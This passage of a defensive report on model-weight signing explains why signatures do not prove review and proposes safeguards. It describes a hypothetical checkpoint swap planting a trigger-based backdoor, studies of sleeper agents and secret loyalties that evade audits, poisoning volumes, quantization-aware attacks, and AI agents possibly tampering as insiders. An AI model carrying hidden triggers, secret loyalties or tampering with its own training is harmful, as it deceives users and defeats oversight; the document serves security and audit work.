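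Several of NVIDIA's examples are models that someone has changed since training. The verification tutorial uses an NVIDIA model with "pruned" in its name, which means that someone removed some of the weights to make the model smaller. The NIM instructions use a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 labelled "bf16-tool-calling-fix", which suggests that someone repaired the way the model calls outside software, though they may have changed only a settings file. Either way, the files probably have different digests from Meta's, and NVIDIA signed them as publisher. A customer who verifies the signature learns that NVIDIA published this copy of Llama, but not whether it behaves the same way as the model Meta tested.

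### What the signers claim

None of the main organisations behind OMS claims that a signature shows that anyone reviewed the model, but their claims are not the same.

NVIDIA claims the least, telling customers that they can verify that a model "was published by NVIDIA and has not been tampered with". It is more explicit on its page about agent skills, where it says that signing "does not prove a skill is safe", only that the released skill is the one NVIDIA signed. According to the same page, skills are signed after an automated scan, once its findings have been resolved. NVIDIA's description of model signing does not specify such an order.

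OpenSSF's announcement of the format makes almost the same claim as NVIDIA, that the expected source published the model and nobody has tampered with it since. Two months earlier, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) had aimed for more in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. They wrote that nothing on model hubs shows whether an uploaded model matches what its developers intended during training, and proposed signing the model during training to fix this.

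Google goes further and says users can verify that they have "exactly the model that was created by the developers". This is true only if the developers sign as soon as training ends and, as Google notes, the training infrastructure is not compromised. The second condition is a lot to assume, since attackers got into the corresponding systems at Piriform, SolarWinds and 3CX. Google's claim also doesn't apply to a signature made just before publication, like NVIDIA's.

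CoSAI claims that a valid signature assures customers that the model is the one the producer intended to release. It also warns in the same paper that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication. CoSAI is right about that risk, but its claim about signatures is too strong, since Piriform's systems signed a version of CCleaner that Piriform never meant to release. CoSAI recommends signing the model both when training ends and when it is published, which would let the developer compare the two manifests and find any file that changed in between.

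### Plans for richer statements

Besides a list of digests, the signed statement in OMS can include an optional section for extra information. The OMS announcement describes support for this section as still to come, and NVIDIA also describes it as preparation for the future. Sigstore hopes to use it for model cards, which are developers' descriptions of their models. Maruseac and colleagues also mention training data, model version, hardware and compliance information.

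CoSAI has the most developed plan. It distinguishes three kinds of signed claim:

- An integrity claim states that a model has a certain digest.
- A provenance claim states that someone produced the model by a certain process from certain inputs.
- A property claim states something else about the model, such as its score on a particular test.

Each claim includes the name of the person or organisation making it. Customers decide whom to believe and can stop trusting anyone whose claim proves false. Like Microsoft's original scheme for code signing, this approach relies on reputation and works poorly against an intruder.

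CoSAI also describes three levels of maturity. At the lowest, the developer signs the model's files. At the next, signatures link a model to the ones it came from, so a company that fine-tunes or compresses a model can record the original as well as the result. At the highest, developers sign detailed statements about how they made a model, and customers' software automatically applies rules to those statements, such as refusing models trained on data the customer doesn't trust. NVIDIA's current signatures seem to be at the lowest level. At the second level, the customer of the repaired Llama could trace it back to Meta's files, if Meta had signed them.

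Property claims could in principle include a signed statement about review, but OMS does not yet have a standard one.

### Who signs in late 2026

Apart from NVIDIA, IBM is the clearest example. Its *Signature verification* explains how to check Granite models through Sigstore. Customers have to confirm that the signer was the account Granite.Preview@ibm.com. They learn that someone with access to that address signed the files, but not who it was or what IBM did beforehand. IBM calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing uses. Its instructions refer to an October 2025 version of the library, and that version's listing still labels it alpha software, despite the "stable" release six months earlier.

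The NGC hub signs the models that NVIDIA publishes. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Google's Kaggle in which authors upload models as usual and the hub signs them automatically, using each author's Kaggle identity. The case study lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated OMS but also calls the work an experiment, so it is unclear whether ordinary Kaggle models are now signed.

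Signing at upload is convenient, and it would help a customer distinguish Meta's account from an impostor's. But the signature protects the model only once the model reaches the hub. Someone who altered the weights beforehand, or who stole the author's password, would get a genuine signature. The hub also vouches for the author, so an intruder in its systems might be able to sign in any author's name. CoSAI says model signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model. That is true if the developer signs before uploading and customers check that the signature is the developer's, but not if the hub does the signing.

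Hugging Face, where many developers publish open weights, does not appear to have built-in model signing, though the evidence for this is thin. In April 2025, Red Hat listed integration with Hugging Face as a future possibility. Developers can still upload a signature file alongside their models.

A few examples are not enough to estimate how many developers sign their weights. To find out whether a particular model is signed, a customer has to look for a signature file in the release and for a statement from the developer, preferably on its own website, that names the expected key or account.

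### Customers who only have an API

Many customers never receive a model's weights. They send requests through an application programming interface (API), and the provider runs the model on its own machines. Without the weight files, these customers can't compute a digest, so they can't verify a signature even if the provider has signed every checkpoint.

The encrypted connection lets customers check that they have reached the provider's real server and that nobody altered the replies on the way. A reply may also include a model name, but the provider supplies that name, and customers have no way to link it to particular weights. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, writes that no production system signs individual outputs in a way that ties them to a model version.

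A customer can also send the same test questions regularly and watch for changes in the answers. This might reveal that the provider has switched to a very different model, but it is weak evidence about tampering. Answers can vary even when the weights haven't changed, for example because the provider has changed its instructions to the model or its serving software. CoSAI notes that failures in AI systems are often subtle and may show only over many interactions. The tests would probably miss a backdoor that responded only to rare inputs, just as almost any customer's tests would have missed the second stage of the CCleaner malware.

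If the developer has also released the weights, the customer has a better option. They can download a signed copy, verify it and run it themselves, or pay another company to run it. A customer who uses a hosting company must still trust that company, but the host can at least verify the developer's signature before loading the model. CoSAI recommends that hosts do this as close as possible to when the model is used. If the developer offers only an API, nobody outside the company can verify the signature.

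## Whether a signature on weights shows that they were reviewed

A valid signature on a model's weights shows which key signed the files, but not whether anyone reviewed them. To check whether the developer tested those files, a customer would also need the digest of the tested checkpoint, which the signature doesn't provide.

If nothing ever happened to weights between testing and signing, the gap would matter much less. In practice a lot can happen there.

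### From candidate checkpoint to signed release

After evaluators have tested a candidate checkpoint and somebody with the authority to do so has approved it, staff may still change the weights, for example in these ways:

- Merging adds a separately trained set of adjustments, called an adapter, to the main weights. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained one adapter to give a model a hidden behaviour and another to stop it from confessing, then combined the two by summing their weights.
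- Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight and 35 GB at 4 bits. The rounding changes nearly every number.
- Conversion rewrites the weights in another file format. The numbers may stay the same, but the digest changes.

Packaging and signing come after these changes.

A review can also cover more than one checkpoint. OpenAI's 2024 system card for its o1 model lists, under *Scope of testing*, a near-final checkpoint and the version of 5 December among those tested. OpenAI had improved how the model followed instructions and formats after the near-final checkpoint, and it judged that the earlier results still applied. That judgement is reasonable for small changes, but it depends on OpenAI knowing what its staff had changed. Comparing the two checkpoints' digests would not show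 whether OpenAI or an intruder had done the extra training.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a similar passage from Anthropic's system card for that model. To check whether the model had deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities, Anthropic sampled 1,000 test transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot and a "helpful-only" one. Testing several snapshots is good practice because it shows how behaviour changes during training. But it means that "Anthropic tested Opus 4.6" refers to several checkpoints, and a customer has only one of them.

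The table places the tampering from the software incidents on this path.

| Stage | What tampering would look like | Closest software incident | Signature check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Poisoned examples teach the model a hidden behaviour before anyone tests it | None of them; malicious source code that wins approval would be similar | Passes |
| Storage after approval | Someone replaces the approved checkpoint with another | ASUS, where attackers altered a finished program | Passes |
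| Merging, quantization or conversion | The tool alters the weights while processing them | SolarWinds and probably CCleaner | Passes |
| Packaging | Someone adds a script or alters the tokenizer | 3CX's two altered libraries | Passes |
| Signing | Someone signs an altered copy of a withdrawn model | X_TRADER, a retired program with a new signature | Passes |
| Download | Someone alters the files on a server | eScan, if its signature was invalid | Fails |

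### Two checkpoints and one valid signature

Suppose a developer tests checkpoint A, whose weights file has a digest beginning 3fa9. (These digests are invented.) The evaluators find nothing dangerous and the developer approves A. The night before the release, someone with access to the storage replaces the file with checkpoint B. They made B by training A a little longer, so that it writes code with security flaws whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. B has the same file name and size as A, but its digest begins c07e. Then:

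1. The signing system computes the digest of the file it finds, c07e, and writes it into the manifest.
2. It signs the manifest with the developer's key.
3. A customer downloads B, computes its digest and gets c07e.
4. The customer's software finds c07e in the manifest, and the signature on the manifest verifies under the expected key.

Every step worked correctly, but none of them used 3fa9, the digest of A. Someone inside or outside the company could detect the swap only if they had recorded that digest at the time of the tests and compared it with the digest of B.

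The comparison has limits of its own, which appear if the story changes a little.

| What happened | Tested digest | Signed digest | Signature | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer released A unchanged | 3fa9 | 3fa9 | Verifies | Same |
| Someone swapped A for B after the review | 3fa9 | c07e | Verifies | Different |
| The developer quantized A after the review | 3fa9 | 81d2 | Verifies | Different |
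| B was already in place when the evaluators arrived | c07e | c07e | Verifies | Same |

The signature verifies in all four rows. The comparison detects the swap, but it also flags legitimate quantization in the same way and misses a hidden behaviour that the evaluators failed to notice when they tested the model. Tampering after a review is therefore a separate problem from tampering that the review missed. Better record-keeping can solve the first, but only better tests or better control over training can help with the second.

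Making a checkpoint like B is not very hard. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) taught a model with 7 billion weights to answer a fixed trigger sentence with a fixed reply, which it did every time after 896 training examples. At around 1,000 examples it also gave the reply to about a fifth of the inputs without the trigger, and this rate fell to 1% only after 16,000. Evaluators would probably notice a model that misfired so often, so an attacker who has to get past a review needs the longer training. An attacker who swaps the file after the review can skip it, because the evaluators never test the swapped file.

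*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, also suggests that swapping in a specially trained model would probably be the easiest way to get a secretly loyal AI into wide use if companies don't prevent swaps. This is partly because nobody would have audited the replacement. The note's author suspects that frontier AI companies do not yet prevent swaps reliably. But the author is an outsider who describes the research as rough, and the companies may have controls that they don't describe in public.

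### Testing the file itself

Connecting a review to a release is in one respect easier for weights than for software. People who review software mostly read source code, so SolarWinds has to build its product three times to check that the program came from that source. Model evaluators run the weights, so if the developer releases the same file they ran, comparing two digests is enough to connect the review to the release.

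This works only if the evaluators know which file they ran. If they reached the model through an internal service, they may have its name but not its digest. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on hidden tampering with AI systems, recommend periodically checking that the model a company is serving has the expected digest. They add that this is much harder during training because the weights keep changing, so there is no fixed digest to compare against.

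Crude damage to weights is also fairly easy to see. Setting some of the weights to zero would leave an obvious pattern, according to Banerjee and Aarne. Adding random noise would sharply raise the model's error rate, which developers routinely record for each saved checkpoint. A competent attacker would therefore train a replacement, like B, instead of damaging the original.

A matching digest still covers only the weights. A model's answers also depend on its system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider adds to each conversation. Forethought's author worries that someone could swap the prompt as well as the weights, and Banerjee and Aarne note that a malicious prompt could contain the phrase that activates a backdoor. Customers who download the weights can write their own prompt, but those who use the provider's service can't.

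### No code to read and no traffic to notice

Most of the clues that investigators used in the software cases have no equivalent in weights. The altered library in 3CX's app had an odd compile date, and TanStack's packages contained an extra file. Checkpoint B has neither, and its weights differ slightly from A's, as they would after honest training. Banerjee and Aarne contrast a change to a program's code, which security tools can flag, with poisoned training data, whose effect becomes part of what the model has learned.

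Malware in a signed program also has to do something on the victim's machine, which is how Morphisec and Cisco Talos noticed the CCleaner backdoor. B is much harder to detect from its behavior. It behaves like A unless the prompt contains the phrase, and then it writes flawed code that looks like the ordinary mistakes both models make.

The other difficulty is that legitimate changes also cause mismatches. If a developer quantizes every model between testing and release, the signed digest will never match the tested one, and staff will soon stop investigating. 3CX dismissed real alerts for much the same reason, because false alarms about calling apps were common.

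Quantization probably has little effect on behaviour in most cases, but tests on the original weights are still only indirect evidence about the quantized release. If the smaller format keeps only multiples of 0.25, for example, weights of 0.70 and 0.80 both become 0.75. An attacker who knew the rounding rule in advance could look for weights that behave well before rounding and badly after it. Repeating the tests on the quantized model would give much better evidence than assuming that it behaves like the original.

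### Hidden behaviours that tests miss

Comparing digests does not help if the tested checkpoint already had a hidden behaviour. Researchers have planted such behaviours in models to study whether evaluators would notice them.

Much of this work goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). Its main finding, according to Lamerton and Roger, is that backdoors can survive safety training, and that training a model against its own bad responses can hide a backdoor instead of removing it. A later team found that simple probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, could detect these backdoors. It is still unclear whether probes would work on a model whose makers trained it to evade detection.

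In a later experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. According to Policy Gradients' *Conflict of interest*, the teams that succeeded had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that could only ask the model questions failed. Most outside auditors have no more access than the team that failed.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested this more systematically in February 2026. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, with 14 hidden behaviours among them, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It guessed right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

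Results varied widely around these averages. Using only chat, the investigator identified a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. The best tool had success rates above 80% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It gave little or no advantage on models that had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. An attacker would presumably choose the second method because it makes the behaviour harder to detect.

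The investigator also had a big advantage over a real evaluator, since every model it examined had something to find. It could make ten guesses, with no penalty for wrong ones. However, it was a small model working within a fixed budget, and a well-funded human team with more time might do better.

In *AuditBench*, tools that inspect a model's internals did worse than the best methods of questioning it, but Banerjee and Aarne expect internal methods to find backdoors that questioning misses. Both can be true, because many of the behaviours in *AuditBench* show up in ordinary answers, while a backdoor appears only after its trigger. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) supports this reading. Audits that examined only the model's output, without access to the trigger, missed a planted backdoor, but probing the model's internal layers revealed a faint trace.

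In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger reported a case closer to what an attacker might want. They trained open models of three sizes to encourage extreme, harmful acts in favour of one politician. The models did this only when the user already held extreme views that could help that politician. They did so in about 70% of conversations with the right conditions, and in no more than one in 40 when the user's views didn't fit. In ordinary conversations, the models remained very close to the originals.

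The researchers then audited the models with five questioning techniques, giving the auditor different amounts of information. When the auditor did not know which politician the model favoured, every technique failed on every model. There were no detections in 3,150 answers, even though the auditor knew what kind of user would activate the behaviour in a third of the attempts. When the auditor knew the politician, the best technique succeeded 17% of the time.

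Forethought's author guessed in January that questioning a model could probably reveal a secret loyalty in present systems. For a loyalty this narrow, that now looks too optimistic. But Lamerton and Roger worked with fairly small models and did not test any internal methods. Their models' behaviour was also unreliable in unfamiliar conversations, which may have made it both harder to find and less useful to an attacker.

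The researchers had more success with the training data. They asked another AI model to rate 100 random conversations from each training set for anything worrying. Where an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from the poisoned part. Where about 3% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating did. These counts are very small, though they reasonably argue that a single bad example is enough to start an investigation.

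An attacker can also write poisoned data that looks harmless. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned samples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. They also calculate how little the attacker needs. In earlier research, about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. At 1,150 tokens (word fragments) per document, that is 287,500 tokens. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker has to plant a thousand times as much:

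$$250 \times 1150 \times 1000 = 287{,}500{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

For a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, this is about 0.0003% of the data. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model several hundred times larger than any in that research, which nobody has shown. Planting 250,000 documents where a developer will collect them is also much more work than planting 250.

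Poisoning has reportedly happened outside the laboratory too. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which let users bypass the model's safeguards. If DeepSeek had signed R1, the signature would have been valid despite the poisoning.

Inspecting the training data does not protect against a swap. The person who made checkpoint B trained their own copy of the model on their own examples, which were never in the developer's data. A company could therefore have excellent data filters and thorough tests and still release B.

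### What a signature does protect against

Signatures on weights are still useful. Anyone can upload a model under a name that resembles a famous developer's, but customers who know which key to expect can reject the counterfeit. They can also reject a genuine model that someone altered on a download server or on a copy of the site. For customers who get open weights from a third party, these attacks are probably more common than a break-in at the developer. Both are easy to attempt, and signatures stop them almost completely.

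Signatures also help after something goes wrong. If researchers found the hidden behaviour in B, the signed manifest would be strong evidence that the files came from the developer's systems, so the developer could not easily claim they were fake. Customers could use the digest c07e to find every copy of B on their machines.

A signed manifest also lets an outside evaluator compare the released weights with the reviewed ones. An evaluator who kept the digest 3fa9 from the review can see on release day that the manifest contains c07e and ask why. Without the manifest, the evaluator could download the model and compute its digest, but could not be sure that every customer received the same files or that the developer had published them.

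### A malicious update in OpenAI's signing process

These benefits depend on the developer controlling its signing system, and in 2026 AI developers faced the same attacks as other software companies. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) describes how an attack on Axios, a widely used JavaScript library for requesting data over the web, reached the company's process for signing its Mac apps.

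According to Axios' *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), hackers who had taken over a developer's account published two infected updates to the library on 31 March. One of OpenAI's automated workflows downloaded and ran an infected version. That workflow had access to the certificate and notarization credentials for the ChatGPT desktop app, Codex and the Atlas browser.

OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the certificate became available to the workflow. It treated the certificate as stolen anyway, replaced it and planned to revoke the old one on 8 May. This was the right decision, because an unnecessary replacement requires users to install an update, while a stolen certificate left in use could let attackers sign fake OpenAI apps.

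The cause was a misconfigured workflow, one step in the process that lets customers check OpenAI's software. The workflow referred to one of its components by a floating tag, a label that can later point to different code, instead of by a hash, which identifies one exact version. It also accepted new packages immediately, without waiting to see whether someone reported a problem.

Less than six weeks later, the TanStack attack exposed OpenAI's signing certificates again. OpenAI had sped up the installation of protections after the Axios incident but had not finished it. OpenAI found no misuse in either case.

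Both incidents concerned apps, and neither shows that anyone could have reached OpenAI's weights. They do show that malicious code can get into a leading AI company's signing process without anyone targeting that company specifically. If a developer signed weights in a similar workflow, malicious code there might not need to steal a key, because it could change the files just before the workflow signed them, as SUNSPOT did with source code.

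After both incidents, OpenAI could rely on Apple to block fake apps and keep a record of past notarizations. Model weights have no equivalent of Apple. Sigstore's public log gives developers who use it similar records, but it doesn't block anything.

### Insiders who can already sign

The attackers in the software cases had to break in first, and some spent months inside the vendor's network before they could release anything. A staff member who prepares model releases already has the access these attackers worked to obtain. That person could replace A with B and sign B without stealing a key or impersonating anyone. With short-lived certificates, the public log would record the correct account.

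Banerjee and Aarne consider insiders a moderately likely source of tampering, though less likely than foreign governments, which may also recruit insiders. Junior researchers have direct access to the data and weights and attract less attention than senior managers. Executives can often override security rules, give a plausible business reason for unusual access, and influence the review itself.

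An executive might also have a motive. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, lists AI company executives among the people a model might secretly serve. It also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That behaviour could have appeared without anyone planting it, but a signature on the model would have verified either way. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that companies stop granting anyone, including executives, access to the training process on the basis of trust or rank.

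The insider threat can be overstated. Employees risk their careers and possibly prison, and internal records may show who touched a file, while foreign hackers are much less likely to be arrested. However, Banerjee and Aarne note that US prosecutors have apparently never tested the main computer-crime law against an employee who tampered with a model using access they were allowed to have. A public signature usually identifies a company or a workflow, so it doesn't help much in finding the person responsible. As at Piriform, investigators would need the company's internal logs.

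An AI system could also act as an insider. Banerjee and Aarne include AI agents with goals of their own among the possible attackers, because companies increasingly let models write code and help train later models. They thought models at the time probably couldn't carry out such an attack, but expected that to change soon.

Stronger protection against outsiders doesn't solve this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely released model as of September 2026, reports stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints during internal development. Encryption makes weights harder to steal, and it may stop an intruder from making a useful B out of a copy of A. But anyone who converts or packages the model must be able to decrypt it. That person may also have access to the review record, and if they can change 3fa9 to c07e there, the comparison meant to expose the swap will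 show a match.

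## Ways to tie a signature to a review

Developers could protect the comparison between tested and released weights in five ways. Each gives part of the evidence to someone other than the staff who release the model. As before, the evaluators approved checkpoint A (digest 3fa9), and someone swapped in checkpoint B (digest c07e).

### Publishing the tested digest

The cheapest measure is for the evaluators to publish the digest of what they tested:

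1. Before testing, they compute the digest of each weights file on the machine that will run the model.
2. They include the digests in their report.
3. They publish the digests before the release, on a site that the release staff can't edit.
4. On release day, anyone can compare them with the signed manifest.

A machine that hashes 2 GB per second would need about 66 seconds to compute the digest of the 131 GB copy of Llama that NVIDIA distributes. The digest reveals nothing useful about the weights, so secrecy is not a good reason to withhold it. Giving evaluators access to the files is harder.

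Publication helps only if somebody compares the signed release with the reviewed version, and nobody did this with ASUS's archive. API customers can't make the comparison because they don't have the weights. Even for those who can, legitimately quantized weights will look as if they had been swapped, because quantization changes them.

### Requiring the reviewers' signatures

The developer can also build the comparison into the signing system:

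1. Each evaluator has a signing key on a device that the release staff don't control.
2. After testing A, the evaluators sign a statement that the files with digest 3fa9 passed.
3. When staff submit a release, the signing system computes the digest of the submitted files itself.
4. It signs only if enough evaluators have signed that digest. If staff submit B, it computes c07e, finds no evaluator's signature and refuses.

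Tying each signature to a review of the exact file is stricter than having two people approve each release, because they might approve a version number without checking which file it refers to. It also addresses a threat described in *in-toto security self-assessment* (Torres-Arias and Cappos, 2019), in which an attacker uses a hardware security module to sign a malicious copy of a package.

The evaluators' keys need to be on separate systems. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing any one key, and each theft is independent of the others. If the system requires both of two keys, the attacker's chance of getting them is:

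$$0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$$

If each signing key has a 5% chance of being stolen, independently of the others, and a release requires two keys, the chance that an attacker can sign a release is one in 400. If a release requires any two of three keys, so that it can go ahead when one evaluator is ill, the chance is about 0.7%. But if all the keys are on the company's network, one break-in could expose them all, and the chance rises towards 5%.

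The main drawback is delay. Correcting a single settings file changes the manifest, so the evaluators must sign again, and staff in a hurry may press them to sign without retesting. The measure also does not protect against a thief who copies the developer's release key and signs B on another machine.

### Signed records of each change

If the developer changes the weights after the review, customers need evidence that connects the released files to the tested ones. The makers of in-toto, whose statement format model signatures already use, designed it to provide this for software. The project owner signs a layout, a file that lists the steps of production, who may perform each one, and how files pass from one step to the next. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the digests that went in and came out. Applied to A, the records might look like this:

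| Step | Who signs | Digest in | Digest out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Evaluators | 3fa9 | 3fa9 |
| Quantization | Conversion team | 3fa9 | 81d2 |
| Packaging | Release team | 81d2 | 81d2, in the manifest |

The customer's software checks that the owner signed the layout, that the layout hasn't expired, that authorised people signed every step, and that the digests connect. It then runs any other inspections the owner has specified, and blocks the installation if any check fails. If someone had replaced A with B before quantization, the second row would start with c07e and the records would not connect.

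The method suits developers who already have an automated, documented release process. Others would have to create one first, and a mistake in the layout could block legitimate releases.

Torres-Arias and Cappos also explain that an attacker who steals an evaluator's key could forge a test result, which they call a "fake-check". An attacker who steals the owner's key could rewrite the layout to remove the review step. Torres-Arias and Cappos recommend keeping the owner's key offline and requiring several people's signatures for sensitive steps.

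X41 D-Sec's *Source Code Audit on the in-toto Framework* (2023) found that people performing one step could not verify the data they received from earlier steps, so tampering could go unnoticed until the final check. A developer should run that check before signing the release and not leave it only to customers.

The records also can't show whether a step was harmful. If the quantization tool tampers with the weights, it can still record the correct digest of its altered output. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes a partial remedy in which the tool would also record how far it moved the weights in each layer, and verifiers would reject unusually large changes.

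The earlier format keeps only multiples of 0.25, so honest rounding never moves a weight by more than 0.125. A tool that turned 0.70 into 1.00, a change of 0.30, would fail a check against that limit. But the check can't detect weights that an attacker prepared with the rounding in mind, and Sharif cites research in which such an attack succeeded 88.7% of the time. If the tool always produces the same output from the same input, an outside party with a copy of A could also repeat the quantization and compare digests.

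Sharif's proposed chain runs from the training data through the weights and quantization to the model's deployment and each of its answers. Every answer would carry a signature and the digest of the weights that produced it, so if the evaluators had published 3fa9, API customers could compare the two digests. But the chain has no stage for evaluation or approval, and Sharif acknowledges that an attacker with the provider's root key could forge the whole chain. The draft was one person's proposal, and it expired on 2 October 2026 after six months.

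### A public log of every release

A public log prevents a developer, or an intruder, from releasing a file in secret, provided customers' software refuses files that aren't in the log. In the version set out in Sigstore's *Threat Model*:

1. The signer logs in and receives a short-lived certificate, which Sigstore records in a public log.
2. The signer's software adds the file's digest, the signature and the certificate to a second log, called Rekor.
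3. The customer's software checks both logs before trusting the file.
4. The owner of the signing identity watches the logs for signatures it didn't make.

Sigstore's *Security model* requires customers' software to reject certificates that are missing from the log, but developers still have to watch for misuse of their own identities. In *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025), Trail of Bits describes its work to prepare Sigstore's monitoring tool for production use. The company says a possible next step is a hosted service that would alert developers without requiring them to run the tool themselves.

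The log costs developers little, but they have to monitor it and depend on it being available. Sigstore aims to keep its public log available 99.5% of the time, which allows about 44 hours of downtime a year. During an outage, developers might be unable to record new releases, but customers could still check older ones because each signature comes with the log's signed promise to record it.

Apple built a similar rule into Private Cloud Compute, its servers for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company records digests of all the code these servers run in a public, append-only log. A user's device encrypts its request so that only servers that prove they are running logged software can read it. Devices would not send any data to a server on which an intruder had installed unlogged software.

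Apple publishes each version of its Private Cloud Compute software for inspection within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant software updates become available, if sooner. A malicious version could therefore be in use for weeks before outsiders examined it. Once a version is published, outsiders can download the programs, check the log's consistency and run a simulated server, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. Apple's list of what it publishes covers the operating system, applications and other executable programs but doesn't mention model weights, and its research tools run demonstration models. The log is a good example of how to make customers' devices reject unlisted software, but Apple doesn't claim it shows which weights anyone reviewed.

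### An outside check of the released file

The developer can also give an outside party the tested digest and let it examine the release:

1. The outsider computes the digest of A during the review and keeps its own copy of the result.
2. On release day, it downloads the model the way an ordinary customer would, so that the developer can't prepare a special copy for it.
3. It compares the two digests.
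4. If the digests differ, it asks why and repeats the tests on the released file.

Comparing digests takes minutes, while repeating the tests may take weeks of specialists' time and expensive hardware. Retesting a quantized model is worth the time and expense, though it can miss the same hidden behaviours as the first tests. If the developer offers only an API, an outside reviewer needs access inside the company.

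### How the measures would have worked in each incident

The table assumes that each software vendor's testers examined the finished program and recorded its digest, as model evaluators could. "If checked" means the measure works if customers' software refuses any file that lacks the digest, record or log entry. The last row is the hypothetical checkpoint swap.

| | Published digest | Reviewers' signatures | Change records | Public log | Outside check |
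|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCleaner | No | No | With a second build | No | Perhaps |
| SolarWinds | No | No | With a second build | No | Probably not |
| 3CX | No | No | Probably | No | Probably |
| DAEMON Tools | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No | Perhaps |
| ASUS | If checked | Unknown | If checked | If checked | Probably |
| X_TRADER | If checked | Unknown | If checked | If checked | Probably not |
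| eScan | If checked | No | If checked | If checked | Probably not |
| TanStack | If checked | If npm required them | With a separate test record | Probably not | After half an hour |
| Mistral's Python package | If checked | If PyPI required them | If checked | If checked | Probably not in time |
| Checkpoint B | If checked | Yes | If checked | No | Yes |

CCleaner, the SolarWinds software and the 3CX app already contained malicious code when they left the build environment. The testers would therefore have recorded and signed the digest of the malicious program, and the log would have listed it as an ordinary release.

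For CCleaner and SolarWinds, the change records would have listed clean source code as the input and a program as the output, as they do for an honest build. They would have exposed the tampering only if two builders on separate machines had to report the same result, as SolarWinds' parallel builds now ensure. For 3CX, the records would probably have shown that two libraries differed from the official Electron release, though intruders on the build servers might have falsified the records.

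An outside check might have caught the malicious CCleaner update, because Morphisec and Cisco Talos noticed its behaviour. It would probably have caught the 3CX app too, since several security products flagged the Windows version. SUNBURST stayed dormant at first, and two outside security companies missed it during a support case. The DAEMON Tools backdoor ran whenever the computer started, which would have made it easier for a tester to detect, but it went unnoticed for about a month.

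Disc Soft hasn't explained when the attackers altered DAEMON Tools. If they did it after testing, the digest, the reviewers' signatures and the change records could all have exposed it. If they did it during the build, the digest and the signatures would not have revealed it. Either way, the releases would have looked normal in the log.

The infected ASUS updaters, X_TRADER, the eScan file and Mistral's malicious package all appear to have bypassed the vendor's normal release process, so they would have had no tested digest or change record. The log would have helped only if customers' software rejected unlogged files, because otherwise the attackers could have left theirs out. If they had logged a file, the vendor could have spotted the entry. Any new entry for X_TRADER would have been suspicious, because Trading Technologies had retired the program.

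A signing system that requires reviewers' signatures can reject only the files submitted to it. Nobody knows whether the attackers who signed the ASUS updaters and X_TRADER used the vendor's system or a copied key. The eScan attackers probably didn't use eScan's signing system. The attackers uploaded the Mistral package directly to PyPI, so PyPI would have had to require the reviewers' signatures.

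An outsider who regularly fetched ASUS updates during the five-month campaign would probably have received an infected one. Few people would think to check a retired program like X_TRADER. The eScan file was available for two hours and Mistral's package for about three, so most outside checks would have come too late.

No maintainer had tested TanStack's malicious packages, so a published list of tested digests would not have included them. Reviewers' signatures would have stopped them if npm had required the signatures and the maintainers hadn't signed out of habit. The packages' build provenance, a kind of change record, was genuine and passed verification. The tests failed, so there would have been no signed record from a separate machine that they had succeeded. Sigstore's log would have shown the expected workflow at a time when the maintainers were expecting new versions. Someone outside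 the project reported the malware, but only after about half an hour.

The measures work best on checkpoint B, because the evaluators had tested the exact file that the developer meant to release. The signing system would refuse to sign c07e, no record would connect it to 3fa9, and an outsider comparing the two digests would see that they differ. The public log alone would not reveal the swap, because c07e would appear there as the one expected release.

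### What gets past all five measures

If the evaluators and release staff collude, they can approve B, publish c07e as the tested digest, sign false change records and log the release. An honest outsider who received B during the review would find that it matched the release. More signers make collusion harder but can't rule it out, especially if one executive can dismiss all of them.

The measures also don't help if the review missed a hidden behaviour already in A. A different team might find it by retesting, but Lamerton and Roger's audits give little reason to expect that for a narrow secret loyalty.

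### Who could hold the second key

The second signer has to examine the file personally, keep the signing key out of the developer's reach and be free to refuse. Another team at the company could easily examine the file and would be available for urgent releases. This would protect against one dishonest employee or one stolen account, but not against an executive who can overrule both teams.

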